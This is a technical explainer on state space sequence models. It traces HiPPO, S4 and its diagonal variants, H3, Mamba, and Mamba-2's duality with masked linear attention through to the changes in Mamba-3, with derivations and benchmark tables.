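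They derive $A$ from the problem of keeping $N$ numbers from which one can reconstruct the past signal as accurately as possible, and updating them as the signal continues. They fit a polynomial of degree below $N$ to the past and store its coefficients. A weighting sets which parts of the past the fit should match best. If the basis polynomials are orthogonal under that weighting, each coefficient is a weighted average of the signal multiplied by one polynomial. Differentiating these averages with respect to time gives an equation of the form $h' = Ah + Bx$, so $A$ and $B$ are calculated rather than learned in training.

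The version that S4 builds on, HiPPO-LegS, originally weights the whole past equally. With two coefficients $a$ and $b$ its equations are

$$a' = \frac{1}{t}\,(x - a), \qquad b' = \frac{1}{t}\,(\sqrt3\,x - \sqrt3\,a - 2b)$$

Here $a$ is the average of the signal so far, and $b$ measures its linear trend. Further coefficients would record finer and finer curves.

S4 uses the same matrices but drops the factor $1/t$, because a convolution requires a system that does not change over time. At first nobody could explain why the result still worked. Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train Your HiPPO*, proved that the state then describes the past under a weighting that decays as $e^{-\tau}$ with age $\tau$. The two coefficients become

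$$a = \int_0^\infty e^{-\tau} x(t-\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad b = \sqrt3 \int_0^\infty e^{-\tau}(2e^{-\tau}-1)\,x(t-\tau)\,d\tau$$

The first coefficient, $a$, behaves like the leaking tank described earlier. The second, $b$, gives positive weight to inputs younger than 0.69 time units and negative weight to older ones. If the past contains a single brief pulse of age $\tau$, the ratio $b/a$ equals $\sqrt3(2e^{-\tau}-1)$, so we can calculate the pulse's age from the ratio and then its size from $a$. A longer signal needs more coefficients. In one demonstration, 64 coefficients summarised a signal of 10,000 steps, accurately for the recent past and more coarsely further back.

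One time unit corresponds to $1/\Delta$ steps, so $\Delta$ sets the length of the memory. S4 starts training with a different $\Delta$ in each channel, between 0.001 and 0.1, which means typical ages of 10 to 1,000 steps. Gu, Johnson and colleagues tested this interpretation by training single-layer models to repeat a noise signal after 1,000 steps. They used a variant of S4 whose memory is a sliding window of $2/\Delta$ steps. With a window of 1,000 steps, the error was 0.008. With a window of 500 steps and the matrices held fixed, it was 0.42, about the same as guessing.

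### Diagonal plus low rank, then simply diagonal

To train by convolution, S4 must compute the kernel $C\bar B, C\bar A\bar B, C\bar A^2\bar B, \dots$ for the full length of the sequence. Multiplying by a full matrix at every step takes on the order of $N^2L$ operations and a lot of memory. If $A$ were diagonal, S4 could raise each diagonal entry to its powers separately.

Changing the coordinates of the state leaves the output unchanged, and on paper such a change makes the HiPPO matrix diagonal. However, the required coordinates involve numbers as large as $2^{4N/3}$, which exceeds $10^{25}$ for a state of 64 entries, so rounding errors ruin the result. Gu, Goel and Ré avoid this by splitting the matrix into two parts. For two coefficients the split is

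$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ -\sqrt3 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac12 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} - p\,p^T, \qquad p = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt{1/2} \\ \sqrt{3/2} \end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix on the right shrinks the state while rotating it. It can be diagonalized without any large numbers, and its diagonal entries are then $-0.5 \pm 0.87i$. The remaining term is an outer product, which has rank one, so the literature describes $A$ as "diagonal plus low-rank".

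Powers of such a sum are still awkward to compute, so S4 computes the Fourier transform of the kernel directly. The transform is a geometric series, $\sum_j \bar A^{\,j} z^j$, which equals a single inverse, $(I - z\bar A)^{-1}$, apart from a correction for stopping after $L$ terms. The Woodbury identity reduces the inverse of a diagonal-plus-rank-one matrix to scalar divisions. An inverse Fourier transform then recovers the kernel. The total work grows roughly as $N + L$. In the largest configuration that Gu, Goel and Ré compared, S4 needed 33.5 megabytes of memory, compared with 13,140 for its predecessor.

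Much of this machinery proved unnecessary. In *Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces* (2022), Gupta deleted the rank-one term, and the resulting diagonal model performed nearly as well. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, for any general system some diagonal system has the same kernel, although its parameters may be much larger. *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) explains why the deletion does so little harm. As $N$ grows, the HiPPO system without its rank-one term, and with $B$ halved, approaches the original system. This is specific to the HiPPO matrix, since adding random rank-one terms to it changes the kernels completely.

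Their diagonal model, S4D, has the kernel

$$K_j = \sum_{n} C_n \bar A_n^{\,j} \bar B_n$$

which amounts to $N$ copies of the scalar example with complex numbers in place of 0.9. The real part of each diagonal entry of $A$ determines how fast an input fades, and the imaginary part makes its weight oscillate with age. The simplest variant starts from the entries $-\tfrac12 + i\pi n$.

Gu, Gupta and colleagues also tried a diagonal matrix with the real entries $-1, -2, -3, \dots$, which are the eigenvalues of the HiPPO matrix. Without the oscillation that complex entries provide, accuracy was 5 points lower on images and 10 points lower on spoken words. This agrees with *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), which attributes HiPPO's long memory to the way it represents history and not to its eigenvalues alone. In exact arithmetic, the real diagonal system could form the same kernels as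 HiPPO, but it would need very large coefficients that nearly cancel.

*Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) introduces S5, which keeps the diagonal matrix but replaces S4's many small systems with one larger system that takes the whole input vector. S5 computes its states with a parallel scan instead of a convolution.

### Age as the key

A token's vector has many entries, or channels, and S4 runs a separate recurrence on each. Suppose that all $H$ channels share the same $\bar A$, $\bar B$ and $C$. Placed side by side, their states form a matrix $S_t$ with $N$ rows and $H$ columns, and the recurrences combine into

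$$S_t = \bar A S_{t-1} + \bar B x_t^T, \qquad o_t = S_t^T C^T$$

Each step now writes an outer product, as linear attention does. The input $x_t$ takes the place of the value, $\bar B$ that of the key and $C^T$ that of the query, so $d_k = N$ and $d_v = H$. Unrolling the recurrence gives

$$S_t = \sum_{s \le t} \left(\bar A^{\,t-s}\bar B\right) x_s^T$$

In linear attention, token $s$ keeps the key $k_s$ that the layer computed from its content. In S4, every token starts with the same key, $\bar B$, and each later step multiplies that key by $\bar A$. At time $t$, the key for token $s$ is $\bar A^{\,t-s}\bar B$, which depends only on the token's age, $t-s$. In the continuous two-coefficient system, for example, a new input has the key $(1, 1.73)$, and any input of age 0.69 has the key $(0.5, 0)$.

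The query is fixed too. The score between positions $t$ and $s$ is the kernel entry $K_{t-s}$, which is the same for every text. The layer can therefore return the input from a fixed number of steps back, but it cannot look something up by content. For example, the sequence "red 4, blue 9, green 1, blue" should continue with 9, and if the last word changes to "red", the answer should change to 4. But the layer's output changes only by $K_0(x_{\text{red}} - x_{\text{blue}})$, which does not depend on the numbers earlier in the sequence.

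A full S4 model is less limited than this single linear operation because it applies nonlinear functions at each position and stacks several layers. Later designs such as H3 and Mamba instead let token content affect what the layer stores and reads.

In standard S4, each channel has its own $\bar A$, $\bar B$ and $C$. The state still contains $N \times H$ numbers, but each column has its own sequence of keys, so no single outer product describes the write. The keys still depend on age alone, so the argument about "red" and "blue" still applies, with a separate $K_0$ for each channel. Smith and colleagues note that S4 models with a common state matrix still perform well, though separate matrices often do better. The channels must also share $\Delta$ to obtain the matrix form exactly, whereas standard S4 learns a separate $\Delta$ for each channel.

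If the columns of S4's state share $\bar A$ but have separate input vectors $\bar B$, their sum is the state of S5. S5 therefore stores one vector instead of a matrix, with a longer vector to compensate.

### The long-range results of 2021 and 2022

S4 became known through *Long Range Arena* (2020), a benchmark of classification tasks on sequences of about 1,000 to 16,000 steps. The tasks include evaluating nested lists of operations (ListOps), classifying text one character at a time, and recognising images from a sequence of pixels. In the hardest task, Path-X, a model receives an image of 128 by 128 pixels as one sequence and has to decide whether a path connects two marked points. No model before S4 scored above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

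| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Path-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 53.66 | chance |
| Linear attention | 50.46 | chance |
| S4, 2021 | 80.48 | 88.10 |
| S4D, best variant, 2022 | 85.50 | 92.80 |
| S4, revised training, 2022 | 86.09 | 96.35 |
| S5, 2022 | 87.46 | 98.58 |

Gu, Johnson and colleagues achieved part of the revised result on Path-X by lowering the starting values of $\Delta$ to suit the known length of the task's dependencies.

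S4 had no such lead in language modeling. Gu, Goel and Ré reported that it reached a perplexity of 20.95 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, compared with 20.51 for a transformer of about the same size.

Later work showed that the benchmark had exaggerated the gap. The transformers in these comparisons started from random parameters and saw only the labelled examples of each task. *Never Train from Scratch* (2023) first trained them to predict missing or upcoming parts of the same task's inputs, without any additional data. This raised the average of a transformer with an improved position encoding from 74.28 to 86.21 percent, level with the revised S4. *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers* (Zimerman and Wolf, 2023) also narrowed the gap, by building a preference for nearby positions and for smooth weights into attention without adding trainable parameters. Much of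 S4's advantage therefore seems to have come from a good starting assumption about how signals depend on their past.

An experiment in the original S4 paper supports this. Models with random and with HiPPO matrices all learned to classify their CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, but their accuracies on other images differed by more than 15 points, so the choice of matrix affected how well the models generalised rather than how well they fit the training data.

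### How much of the past survives

Guan, Kubota and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Determines Learning Direction*, measured memory by trying to reconstruct the input from $\tau$ steps ago with a linear function of the current state. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means none. For unpredictable inputs, the scores for all delays add up to at most $N$, the number of entries in the state, so a longer memory is necessarily less precise. For example, a state of 32 entries could hold 32 past inputs perfectly or 320 with a score of 0.1 each.

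Their analysis also explains why the starting matrix matters so much. If the state contains no trace of an input from $\tau$ steps ago, the gradient contains no information about how to use that input, so training has no direct way to extend the memory that far. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a long memory, even if it is faint. They also tried training S4D with its diagonal entries fixed at their starting values. For one standard choice of these values, the best of six runs on Path-X rose from 92.2 to 93.2 percent, while on ListOps it fell from 59.4 to 58.5. Gu, Gupta and colleagues had found a larger drop in a similar test on spoken words, where freezing both $A$ and $B$ lowered accuracy from 88 to 77 percent. They suspected that the initial $\Delta$ had made the memory too short for those recordings, which would fit Guan and colleagues' account.

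A state can keep a trace of the whole past and still make parts of it hard to retrieve. HiPPO's polynomials extend over the entire history, so every entry of the state mixes inputs of all ages. In *WaveSSM*, Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues (2026) replaced them with wavelets, short waves that each cover a limited stretch of time. They gave models a noise signal of 4,000 steps with several marked windows, and at the end asked for the sum of the windows. WaveSSM's error was about a tenth of S4's. Solozabal and colleagues conclude that a decoder cannot separate two windows in HiPPO's state. That seems too strong, because HiPPO is designed to reconstruct the signal at each age and does so well when the signal is simple enough for $N$ coefficients. Noise has far too much detail for that. Wavelets also sort inputs by when they arrived, so they do not add lookup by content.

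Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson (2026), in *HiPPO Zoo*, had to add content dependence to HiPPO as an extension. One of their variants multiplies the whole equation by a positive number $g(t)$, which a small network computes from the current input and the state:

$$h'(t) = g(t)\left[A\,h(t) + B\,x(t)\right]$$

When $g$ is close to zero, the state barely changes, so an unimportant input leaves little trace and the earlier contents hardly age. The effective age of an input from time $s$ is now the integral of $g$ from $s$ to $t$ instead of $t - s$. In a test where the model had to copy informative tokens from a stream full of distractors, $g$ stayed low for the distractors and rose sharply for the informative tokens, which the model reproduced in order.

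## How input-dependent state space models become linear attention

S4 cannot continue "red 4, blue 9, green 1, blue" with 9, because its keys and queries do not depend on the content of the tokens. H3 (2022) addresses this by multiplying the outputs of fixed state space models by vectors computed from the tokens. Mamba (2023) makes the recurrence itself depend on the current token. One further simplification turns Mamba's recurrence into linear attention with a decay.

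### H3: two state space models and two multiplications

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two small tests to look for the cause of the gap between state space models (SSMs) and attention. In associative recall, the model reads letter-number pairs, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", and then a letter it has already seen. After "a" it should answer 2. In the induction head test, it has to recall the token that followed a special marker earlier in the text.

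The H3 layer computes queries, keys and values from the tokens, as attention does. In the simplest case, where each is a single number per token, its output is

$$o = q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{shift}}(k) \odot v\big)$$

The inner SSM's transition shifts every entry of its state down by one place, so the state is a list of the last few inputs. The SSM can return the previous token's key from this list, and multiplying that key by the current value gives $k_{t-1}v_t$. The outer SSM, an S4D layer, carries these products forward. The result is then multiplied by the current token's query.

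With longer vectors, each head forms the outer product $k_{t-1}v_t^T$ and runs the diagonal SSM on every entry of that matrix. If this SSM had one state entry and a transition of 1, it would compute a running sum, and H3 would be linear attention with its keys delayed by one token. In the example, the layer stores the value of "2" under the key of "a" when it reaches the token "2". When "a" comes up again, its query matches that key.

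The table gives accuracy on the tests, in percent, for two-layer models, and perplexity on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters. Gated State Spaces is an earlier SSM designed for language.

| Model | Induction head | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
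| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

S4D did far better than guessing on associative recall, although a single S4D recurrence cannot look anything up by content. The nonlinear functions between its layers evidently help when the task has only 10 symbols and 20 positions. On real text, H3 closed most of the gap between earlier SSMs and the transformer, which suggests that lookup by content was a large part of what those SSMs lacked.

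### Bringing a key and its value together

The delay in H3 solves a problem that linear attention also has. The write $k_t v_t^T$ takes its key and value from the same token, but in "blue 9" the key should come from "blue" and the value from "9". If the vector for "9" contains nothing about "blue", the layer can only store 9 under a key made from "9", and a later "blue" will not retrieve it.

The shift in H3 is one remedy. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) points out that it amounts to a standard local convolution, a weighted sum over the last few tokens. Later models use such a convolution directly, and Mamba and Mamba-2 apply it before the recurrence. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) accordingly describes Mamba-2's state update as acting on inputs that already have a local memory. Suppose some channels of the convolution pass on the current token and others pass on the previous one. At "9", the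 matrix that produces keys can then use the channels containing "blue", and the matrix that produces values can use those containing "9". At the final "blue", the matrix that produces queries has to use the channels containing the current token.

Another remedy is to use two layers, where the first can copy information about "blue" into the vector for "9" and the second can then store the pair. Two-layer transformers solve the induction head test this way. A short convolution does the same within one layer, but only for keys and values a few tokens apart.

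### Mamba: a recurrence that depends on the token

Although H3 writes and reads by content, its transition is the same at every token. Gu and Dao showed why this matters with a test called selective copying, in which a model must reproduce, in order, a few tokens that were scattered among filler tokens at random distances. Multiplications like those in H3 can blank out a filler token, but each filler token still makes the stored ones a step older. Since the spacing is random, a layer that retrieves tokens by age cannot reliably locate them.

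Mamba computes three of the four SSM parameters from the current token. The vectors $B_t$ and $C_t$ are linear functions of $x_t$, and the step size is

$$\Delta_t = \log(1 + e^{z_t})$$

where $z_t$ is a linear function of $x_t$ plus a constant. The logarithm keeps the step size positive. The diagonal matrix $A$, whose entries are negative, remains a fixed parameter, because the token already affects the transition $e^{\Delta_t A}$ through the step size. For one channel the recurrence is

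$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A} h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^T h_t$$

This is the form in the released code. As Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, note, the 2023 paper gives a different discretization, the zero-order hold, which assumes a constant input during each step. With that version, a single state entry, $A = -1$ and $B = 1$, the transition is

$$e^{-\Delta_t} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{z_t}} = 1 - g_t$$

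where $g_t = 1/(1+e^{-z_t})$ lies between 0 and 1. The input then has the factor $1 - e^{-\Delta_t} = g_t$, so

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

LSTMs and GRUs use this kind of gate. At $z_t = -5$ the state keeps 99.3 percent of its old content and takes in very little of the new token, while at $z_t = 5$ the new token replaces almost everything. The model can therefore leave the state nearly unchanged at a filler token and clear it with a large step at the boundary between two unrelated documents.

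Gu and Dao tested all this by exchanging the recurrence inside three architectures. The table shows accuracy on selective copying in percent.

| Architecture around the recurrence | Fixed recurrence (S4) | Input-dependent recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| No multiplications | 18.3 | 97.0 |
| H3 | 57.0 | 99.7 |
| Mamba | 56.4 | 99.8 |

The surrounding multiplications help, but the change in the recurrence solves the task. On the Mamba paper's version of the induction head test, a two-layer Mamba trained on 256 tokens still had perfect accuracy at 1,048,576 tokens, while no other model tested worked beyond twice its training length. The test requires remembering only one token, so it doesn't measure how many pairs a state can hold.

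Placing all channels side by side, as for S4, gives a state with $N$ rows and one column per channel:

$$S_t = \bar A_t \odot S_{t-1} + B_t (\Delta_t \odot x_t)^T, \qquad o_t = S_t^T C_t$$

Each channel has its own step size and its own diagonal of $A$, so $\bar A_t$ is a full table of decays, one for each entry of the state, but all channels share $B_t$ and $C_t$. The write is therefore the outer product of a vector that depends on the token's content and the scaled input vector, and the read uses another content-dependent vector. The only difference from linear attention is the factor that multiplies the old state. In 2023, Gu and Dao described $B_t$ and $C_t$ as controls on what enters and leaves the state, rather than presenting the model this way.

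### State space duality

*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) showed how input-dependent state space models translate into linear attention. Its model, Mamba-2, groups 64 or 128 channels into a head and replaces the table of decays with a single number $a_t$ per head and token. Each term in the state space model then corresponds to a term in linear attention.

| State space model | Linear attention | Symbol |
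|---|---|---|
| Output vector $C_t$ | Query | $q_t$ |
| Input vector $B_t$, with the step size included | Key | $k_t$ |
| Input $x_t$ | Value | $v_t$ |
| State dimension $N$ | Entries per key | $d_k$ |
| Channels per head | Entries per value | $d_v$ |
| Transition $a_t$ | Decay, which determines the mask $L$ | $a_t$ |

In the notation of linear attention, Mamba-2 computes

$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^T, \qquad o_t = S_t^T q_t$$

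To see what this does to a stored pair, substitute the recurrence into itself. The pair from token $s$ enters with weight 1, and every later token multiplies it by its own decay:

$$S_t = \sum_{s \le t} (a_t a_{t-1} \cdots a_{s+1})\, k_s v_s^T$$

For $s = t$ the product is empty and equals 1. Let $L_{ts}$ be the product in brackets, with $L_{ts} = 0$ for $s > t$. Reading with $q_t$ gives

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} L_{ts}\,(q_t^T k_s)\, v_s, \qquad \text{or} \qquad O = \left(L \odot QK^T\right)V$$

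for the whole text at once. This is the formula for masked linear attention, with $L$ where the causal mask $M$ used to be. For three tokens and a constant decay of 0.5 the mask is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If every $a_t = 1$, all entries of $L$ on or below the diagonal are 1, so $L$ is the causal mask and the layer is plain linear attention. If $a_3 = 0$ and the other $a_t$ stay at 1, the last row becomes $(0, 0, 1)$, which permanently erases the first two tokens from the state.

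We can check that the recurrent and masked forms agree using the two-token example from plain linear attention, with $k_1 = (1,0)$, $v_1 = (1,2)$, $k_2 = (0,1)$ and $v_2 = (3,0)$. If $a_2 = 0.5$, the state after both tokens has rows $(0.5, 1)$ and $(3, 0)$, and the query $(0.6, 0.8)$ returns $(2.7, 0.6)$. In the masked form, the first token's score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the output $0.3\,v_1 + 0.8\,v_2$ is also $(2.7, 0.6)$.

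Dao and Gu call this correspondence state space duality. As in plain linear attention, the recurrence and the masked form are two algorithms for the same function. The next section covers a faster training method that uses the masked form within blocks of text and the recurrence between them.

The mask also gives recent tokens more weight, which plain linear attention does not. Dao and Gu see it as a substitute for the position encodings of transformers, except that the tokens determine how quickly the influence of earlier tokens fades. After "red 4, blue 9", tokens with $a_t$ close to 1 barely weaken the stored pairs, even when there are many such tokens.

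*Chimera* (2025) writes several models as one recurrence, $S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + b_t k_t v_t^T$, with different settings. One of them is RetNet (2023), whose decay is constant.

| Model | $a_t$ | $b_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 1 | 1 |
| RetNet | constant $\gamma$ | 1 |
| Mamba-2 | $e^{-\Delta_t}$ | $\Delta_t$ |

In Mamba-2, the step size controls both forgetting and writing. A step size of 0.69 halves the old state and writes the new key-value pair with weight 0.69. To write strongly without forgetting, the model has to increase the magnitude of the key or the value.

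In *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026) derive an SSM from attention in a narrower case, where one matrix produces the query, key and value, and the model reads the state using the current input. Dao and Gu's derivation does not need these restrictions.

### Semiseparable matrices

Mamba-2's single decay is a special case. In a general SSM, which may have a full matrix $A_t$ as its transition, the weight of input $s$ in output $t$ is

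$$M_{ts} = C_t^T A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1} B_s$$

and for each channel the layer multiplies the sequence of inputs by the matrix $M$. Dao and Gu identified these matrices with a class that mathematicians had already studied. A lower triangular matrix is $N$-semiseparable if every block taken from the part on or below its diagonal has rank at most $N$. The rank is the number of independent rows, meaning rows that are not sums of multiples of one another.

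The reason is that later outputs can depend on earlier inputs only through the state. Take any position $j$, a set of outputs from $j$ onwards and a set of inputs up to $j$. Each entry of that block splits at $j$ into two factors:

$$M_{ts} = \left(C_t^T A_t \cdots A_{j+1}\right)\left(A_j \cdots A_{s+1} B_s\right)$$

The left factor is a row of $N$ numbers that depends on $t$, and the right factor is a column of $N$ numbers that depends on $s$. A block whose entries are all such products has rank at most $N$, even if it covers 50,000 outputs and 50,000 inputs. Conversely, every $N$-semiseparable matrix can be written using some $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ with a state of $N$ entries. Dao and Gu therefore treat "SSM" and "semiseparable matrix" as synonyms.

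The mask for $a = 0.5$ is 1-semiseparable. In columns 1 and 2, its rows 2 and 3 are $(0.5, 1)$ and $(0.25, 0.5)$. The second is half the first, so this block has rank 1. The whole matrix still has rank 3, because the rank-1 bound applies only to blocks that contain no entries from above the diagonal.

Softmax attention has no such bound, because the rank of its matrix of exponentiated scores can grow with the length of the text, as the cache does.

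Dao and Gu also prove a converse for layers of the form $(L \odot QK^T)V$, where $QK^T$ comes from a finite number of features and $L$ is any mask that permits fast multiplication. If such a layer can run as an autoregressive process of bounded order, meaning that each step depends on a fixed number of earlier ones however long the text is, then $L$ must be semiseparable. They summarize the result as showing that any kernel attention with a fast recurrent form must be an SSM.

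Mamba-2's mask is 1-semiseparable, but masks of higher order are also possible. A mask of order $r$ can produce patterns that a single decay cannot, but the layer then needs a state with up to $r\,d_k$ rows instead of $d_k$. The theorem does not apply to recurrences that are nonlinear in the state, because no matrix of this form describes them.

### Where the equivalence stops

The title *Transformers are SSMs* is broader than the result. Dao and Gu say in a footnote that the connections hold only for certain kinds of attention. Softmax attention, which has infinitely many features, is not one of them. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) cautions that the duality is an algebraic identity that yields efficient algorithms but does not guarantee anything about task performance, including which layers of a hybrid model should use softmax attention.

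Sieber, Zeilinger and colleagues (2025), in *Design Principles for Sequence Models via Coefficient Dynamics*, propose a different common description that does include the softmax. They follow each key separately. After token $s$ arrives, the transitions of later tokens transform its key, and at time $t$ the value $v_s$ has the weight

$$\frac{1}{\eta_t}\,\phi\!\left(q_t^T A_t \cdots A_{s+1}\, b_s k_s\right)$$

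where $b_s$ scales the key, $\phi$ is any function of one number and $\eta_t$ is a normaliser. In softmax attention $\phi$ is the exponential and the transitions do nothing. In Mamba-2 $\phi$ leaves its input unchanged and the transitions are decays. This covers more models because it keeps one small state for every past token, which for softmax attention is just the key-value cache. The states can merge into one of fixed size when $\phi$ is a polynomial, as Sieber and colleagues prove, and they present this as a requirement for efficient recurrence. It is not a requirement for linear attention in general. The map $\mathrm{elu}+1$ also gives a fixed-size state, but its scores are not a function of the dot product $q^T k$ at all.

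Tokens are harder to ignore with a linear readout than with softmax attention. When $\phi$ is the identity, a token gets zero weight only if its key is exactly perpendicular to the query. The exponential in softmax makes the weight very small for any strongly negative score, which is much easier to learn.

Appending a constant 1 to every value makes the same recurrence also output the normaliser of linear attention, $z_t^T q_t$, where $z_t = a_t z_{t-1} + k_t$. Dividing by the normaliser is a separate step after the linear map. Mamba-2 omits the normalisation, as most later linear attention models do.

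Mamba's own transition lies outside the simplest form of the duality. When each row $n$ of the state has its own decay, no common mask can be pulled out of the dot product. The weight becomes

$$M_{ts} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} L^{(n)}_{ts}\, q_{t,n}\, k_{s,n}$$

which is a sum of $N$ masked attentions, each with a single feature. In the original Mamba the masks also differ between channels. A diagonal transition can let one feature fade in ten tokens while another lasts for thousands, and Mamba-2 gave this up within a head in return for faster training and larger states. Dao and Gu found in 2024 that Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters outperformed a Mamba of 2.8 billion. Two years later the paper on Mamba-3, which both of them supervised, described the simplification as a loss of expressivity that makes Mamba-2 worse when the models have the same inference cost. The two statements are compatible,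 since a larger state can more than make up for a simpler transition but also costs more in generation.

Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, gives a criterion for which models belong together. A model's transitions all become diagonal in one fixed coordinate system exactly when each is diagonalizable and any two of them commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. Mamba, Mamba-2, Mamba-3, RetNet and gated linear attention satisfy this, and so does S4 if its learned transition is diagonalizable. Rochau shows that these models coincide with unnormalised linear attention with multiplicative masks, provided that keys, queries and decays are computed from the current token alone, by the same rules at every position. In general each coordinate needs its own mask, but Rochau credits Hu and colleagues (2025) with finding the exact condition under which a diagonal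 SSM needs only a single 1-semiseparable mask. Models that use the delta rule, an update that corrects what the state already holds, fall outside the class because their transitions do not commute.

The proviso about the current token matters, because without it nearly every linear recurrence would be plain linear attention. Let $P_t = A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_1$ and suppose that all transitions are invertible. The rescaled state $P_t^{-1} S_t$ then follows

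$$P_t^{-1} S_t = P_{t-1}^{-1} S_{t-1} + \left(P_t^{-1} k_t\right) v_t^T$$

which has no transition left, and reading it with the query $P_t^T q_t$ gives the original output. But the new keys and queries depend on every token so far. They are also numerically hopeless if the transitions shrink the state: with a decay of 0.5, the key of the hundredth token is about $10^{30}$ times its original length. An equivalence of outputs alone therefore tells us little about whether two models are alike in practice.

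S4 can satisfy Rochau's criterion, but it is still a poor example of attention because its keys and queries are the same for every text. Dao and Gu say that such time-invariant models are not directly related to attention.

### What Mamba-3 changes

Mamba-3 keeps the decaying matrix memory and changes the write, the transition and the number of pairs per token. The first change comes from the continuous system behind the recurrence. Mamba and Mamba-2 treat the input during a step as if it always had its value at the end of the step. Mamba-3 uses a weighted average of the values at both ends:

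$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_{t-1} v_{t-1}^T + \gamma_t k_t v_t^T$$

$$\alpha_t = e^{\Delta_t A_t}, \qquad \beta_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,\Delta_t\, \alpha_t, \qquad \gamma_t = \lambda_t \Delta_t$$

Here the step size is written separately from the key. The model computes $\lambda_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the token, and $\lambda_t = 1$ gives Mamba-2 back. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\Delta = 0.69$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ for all three tokens, the masks of Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 are

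$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.69 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.35 & 0.69 & 0 \\ 0.17 & 0.35 & 0.69 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.35 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.35 & 0.35 & 0 \\ 0.17 & 0.35 & 0.35 \end{pmatrix}$$

With constant parameters, only the weight of the current token changes. The new rule has more effect when the parameters vary. Once token $s+1$ has arrived, the weight of token $s$ is

$$\alpha_{s+1}\left(\lambda_s \Delta_s + (1-\lambda_{s+1})\,\Delta_{s+1}\right)$$

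so the next token helps to decide how strongly the model stores the present one. The layer is still masked linear attention. Its mask is the product of a decay mask and a matrix with two nonzero diagonals, and it is 2-semiseparable instead of 1-semiseparable. In the example, rows 2 and 3 in columns 1 and 2 are now independent.

The extra term adds $k_{t-1}v_{t-1}^T$, which joins the previous key to the previous value. It does not solve the pairing problem, because "blue 9" requires $k_{t-1}v_t^T$. Lahoti and colleagues nevertheless found that Mamba-3 no longer needs the short convolution. In models with 440 million parameters, perplexity was 15.72 without the convolution and 15.85 with it. Removing the learned constants that Mamba-3 adds to keys and queries raised perplexity to 16.49, and removing the new write rule as well raised it to 16.68.

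They suspect that the constants make the layer behave partly like a convolution. The formulas support this: if every key contains a vector $b$ and every query a vector $c$, each score includes the fixed term $c^T b$, which contributes an average of past values weighted only by the mask. When the decay is fast, this average comes mostly from the last few tokens. One layer could therefore put "blue" into the vector for "9", and the next could store the pair.

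The second change is a rotation. Mamba-3 groups the rows of the state in pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token, in addition to the decay:

$$S_t = \alpha_t R_t S_{t-1} + \gamma_t k_t v_t^T$$

Mamba-3 rotates pairs of coordinates in the state by a matrix $R_t$ at each step. Rotating a pair is equivalent to multiplying a complex number by $e^{i\theta}$, so Mamba-3 is an SSM with complex transitions, like S4. If we leave out the term with $\beta_t$, the score between positions $t$ and $s$ becomes $q_t^T R_t \cdots R_{s+1} k_s$. We can again move the transitions into the keys and queries. This causes no numerical trouble this time, because rotations preserve the length of a vector. The result is a form of rotary position embedding, which many transformers use. Ordinary rotary embeddings turn each pair by a fixed angle per token, but in Mamba-3 the angle depends on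 the content of the tokens. This lets the state track some step-by-step changes, such as parity, that Mamba-2 cannot.

Gu and Dao dropped complex numbers from Mamba in 2023 because real ones worked as well or better on text. Luo, Ullah and colleagues argue in *MIRA* (2026) that this left a systematic gap. They describe Mamba, RetNet and related models as recursive filters, whose poles are the factors by which stored signals change at each step. With a real pole between 0 and 1, a signal can only fade, while a complex pole also lets it oscillate. Among their language models with 65 million parameters, those that allowed complex poles had lower perplexity than one restricted to real poles. The filter view fits S4 best because its factors are the same for every token. In Mamba the factors vary from token to token, and poles do not describe how keys and queries match.

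For the third change, Mamba-3 has a variant that writes several pairs per token:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \gamma_t \sum_{r=1}^{R} k_t^{(r)} v_t^{(r)T}$$

again without rotation and the term with $\beta_t$. It also reads with $R$ queries. Control engineers call such a system multi-input, multi-output. The state stays the same size, and since generation spends most of its time moving the state in and out of memory, the additional arithmetic takes little extra time. Lahoti and colleagues used $R = 4$ and made other parts of the network slightly narrower to keep the number of parameters equal. With 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, perplexity was 10.51 for a transformer, 10.47 for Mamba-2, 10.35 for Mamba-3 with one pair per token and 10.24 with four.

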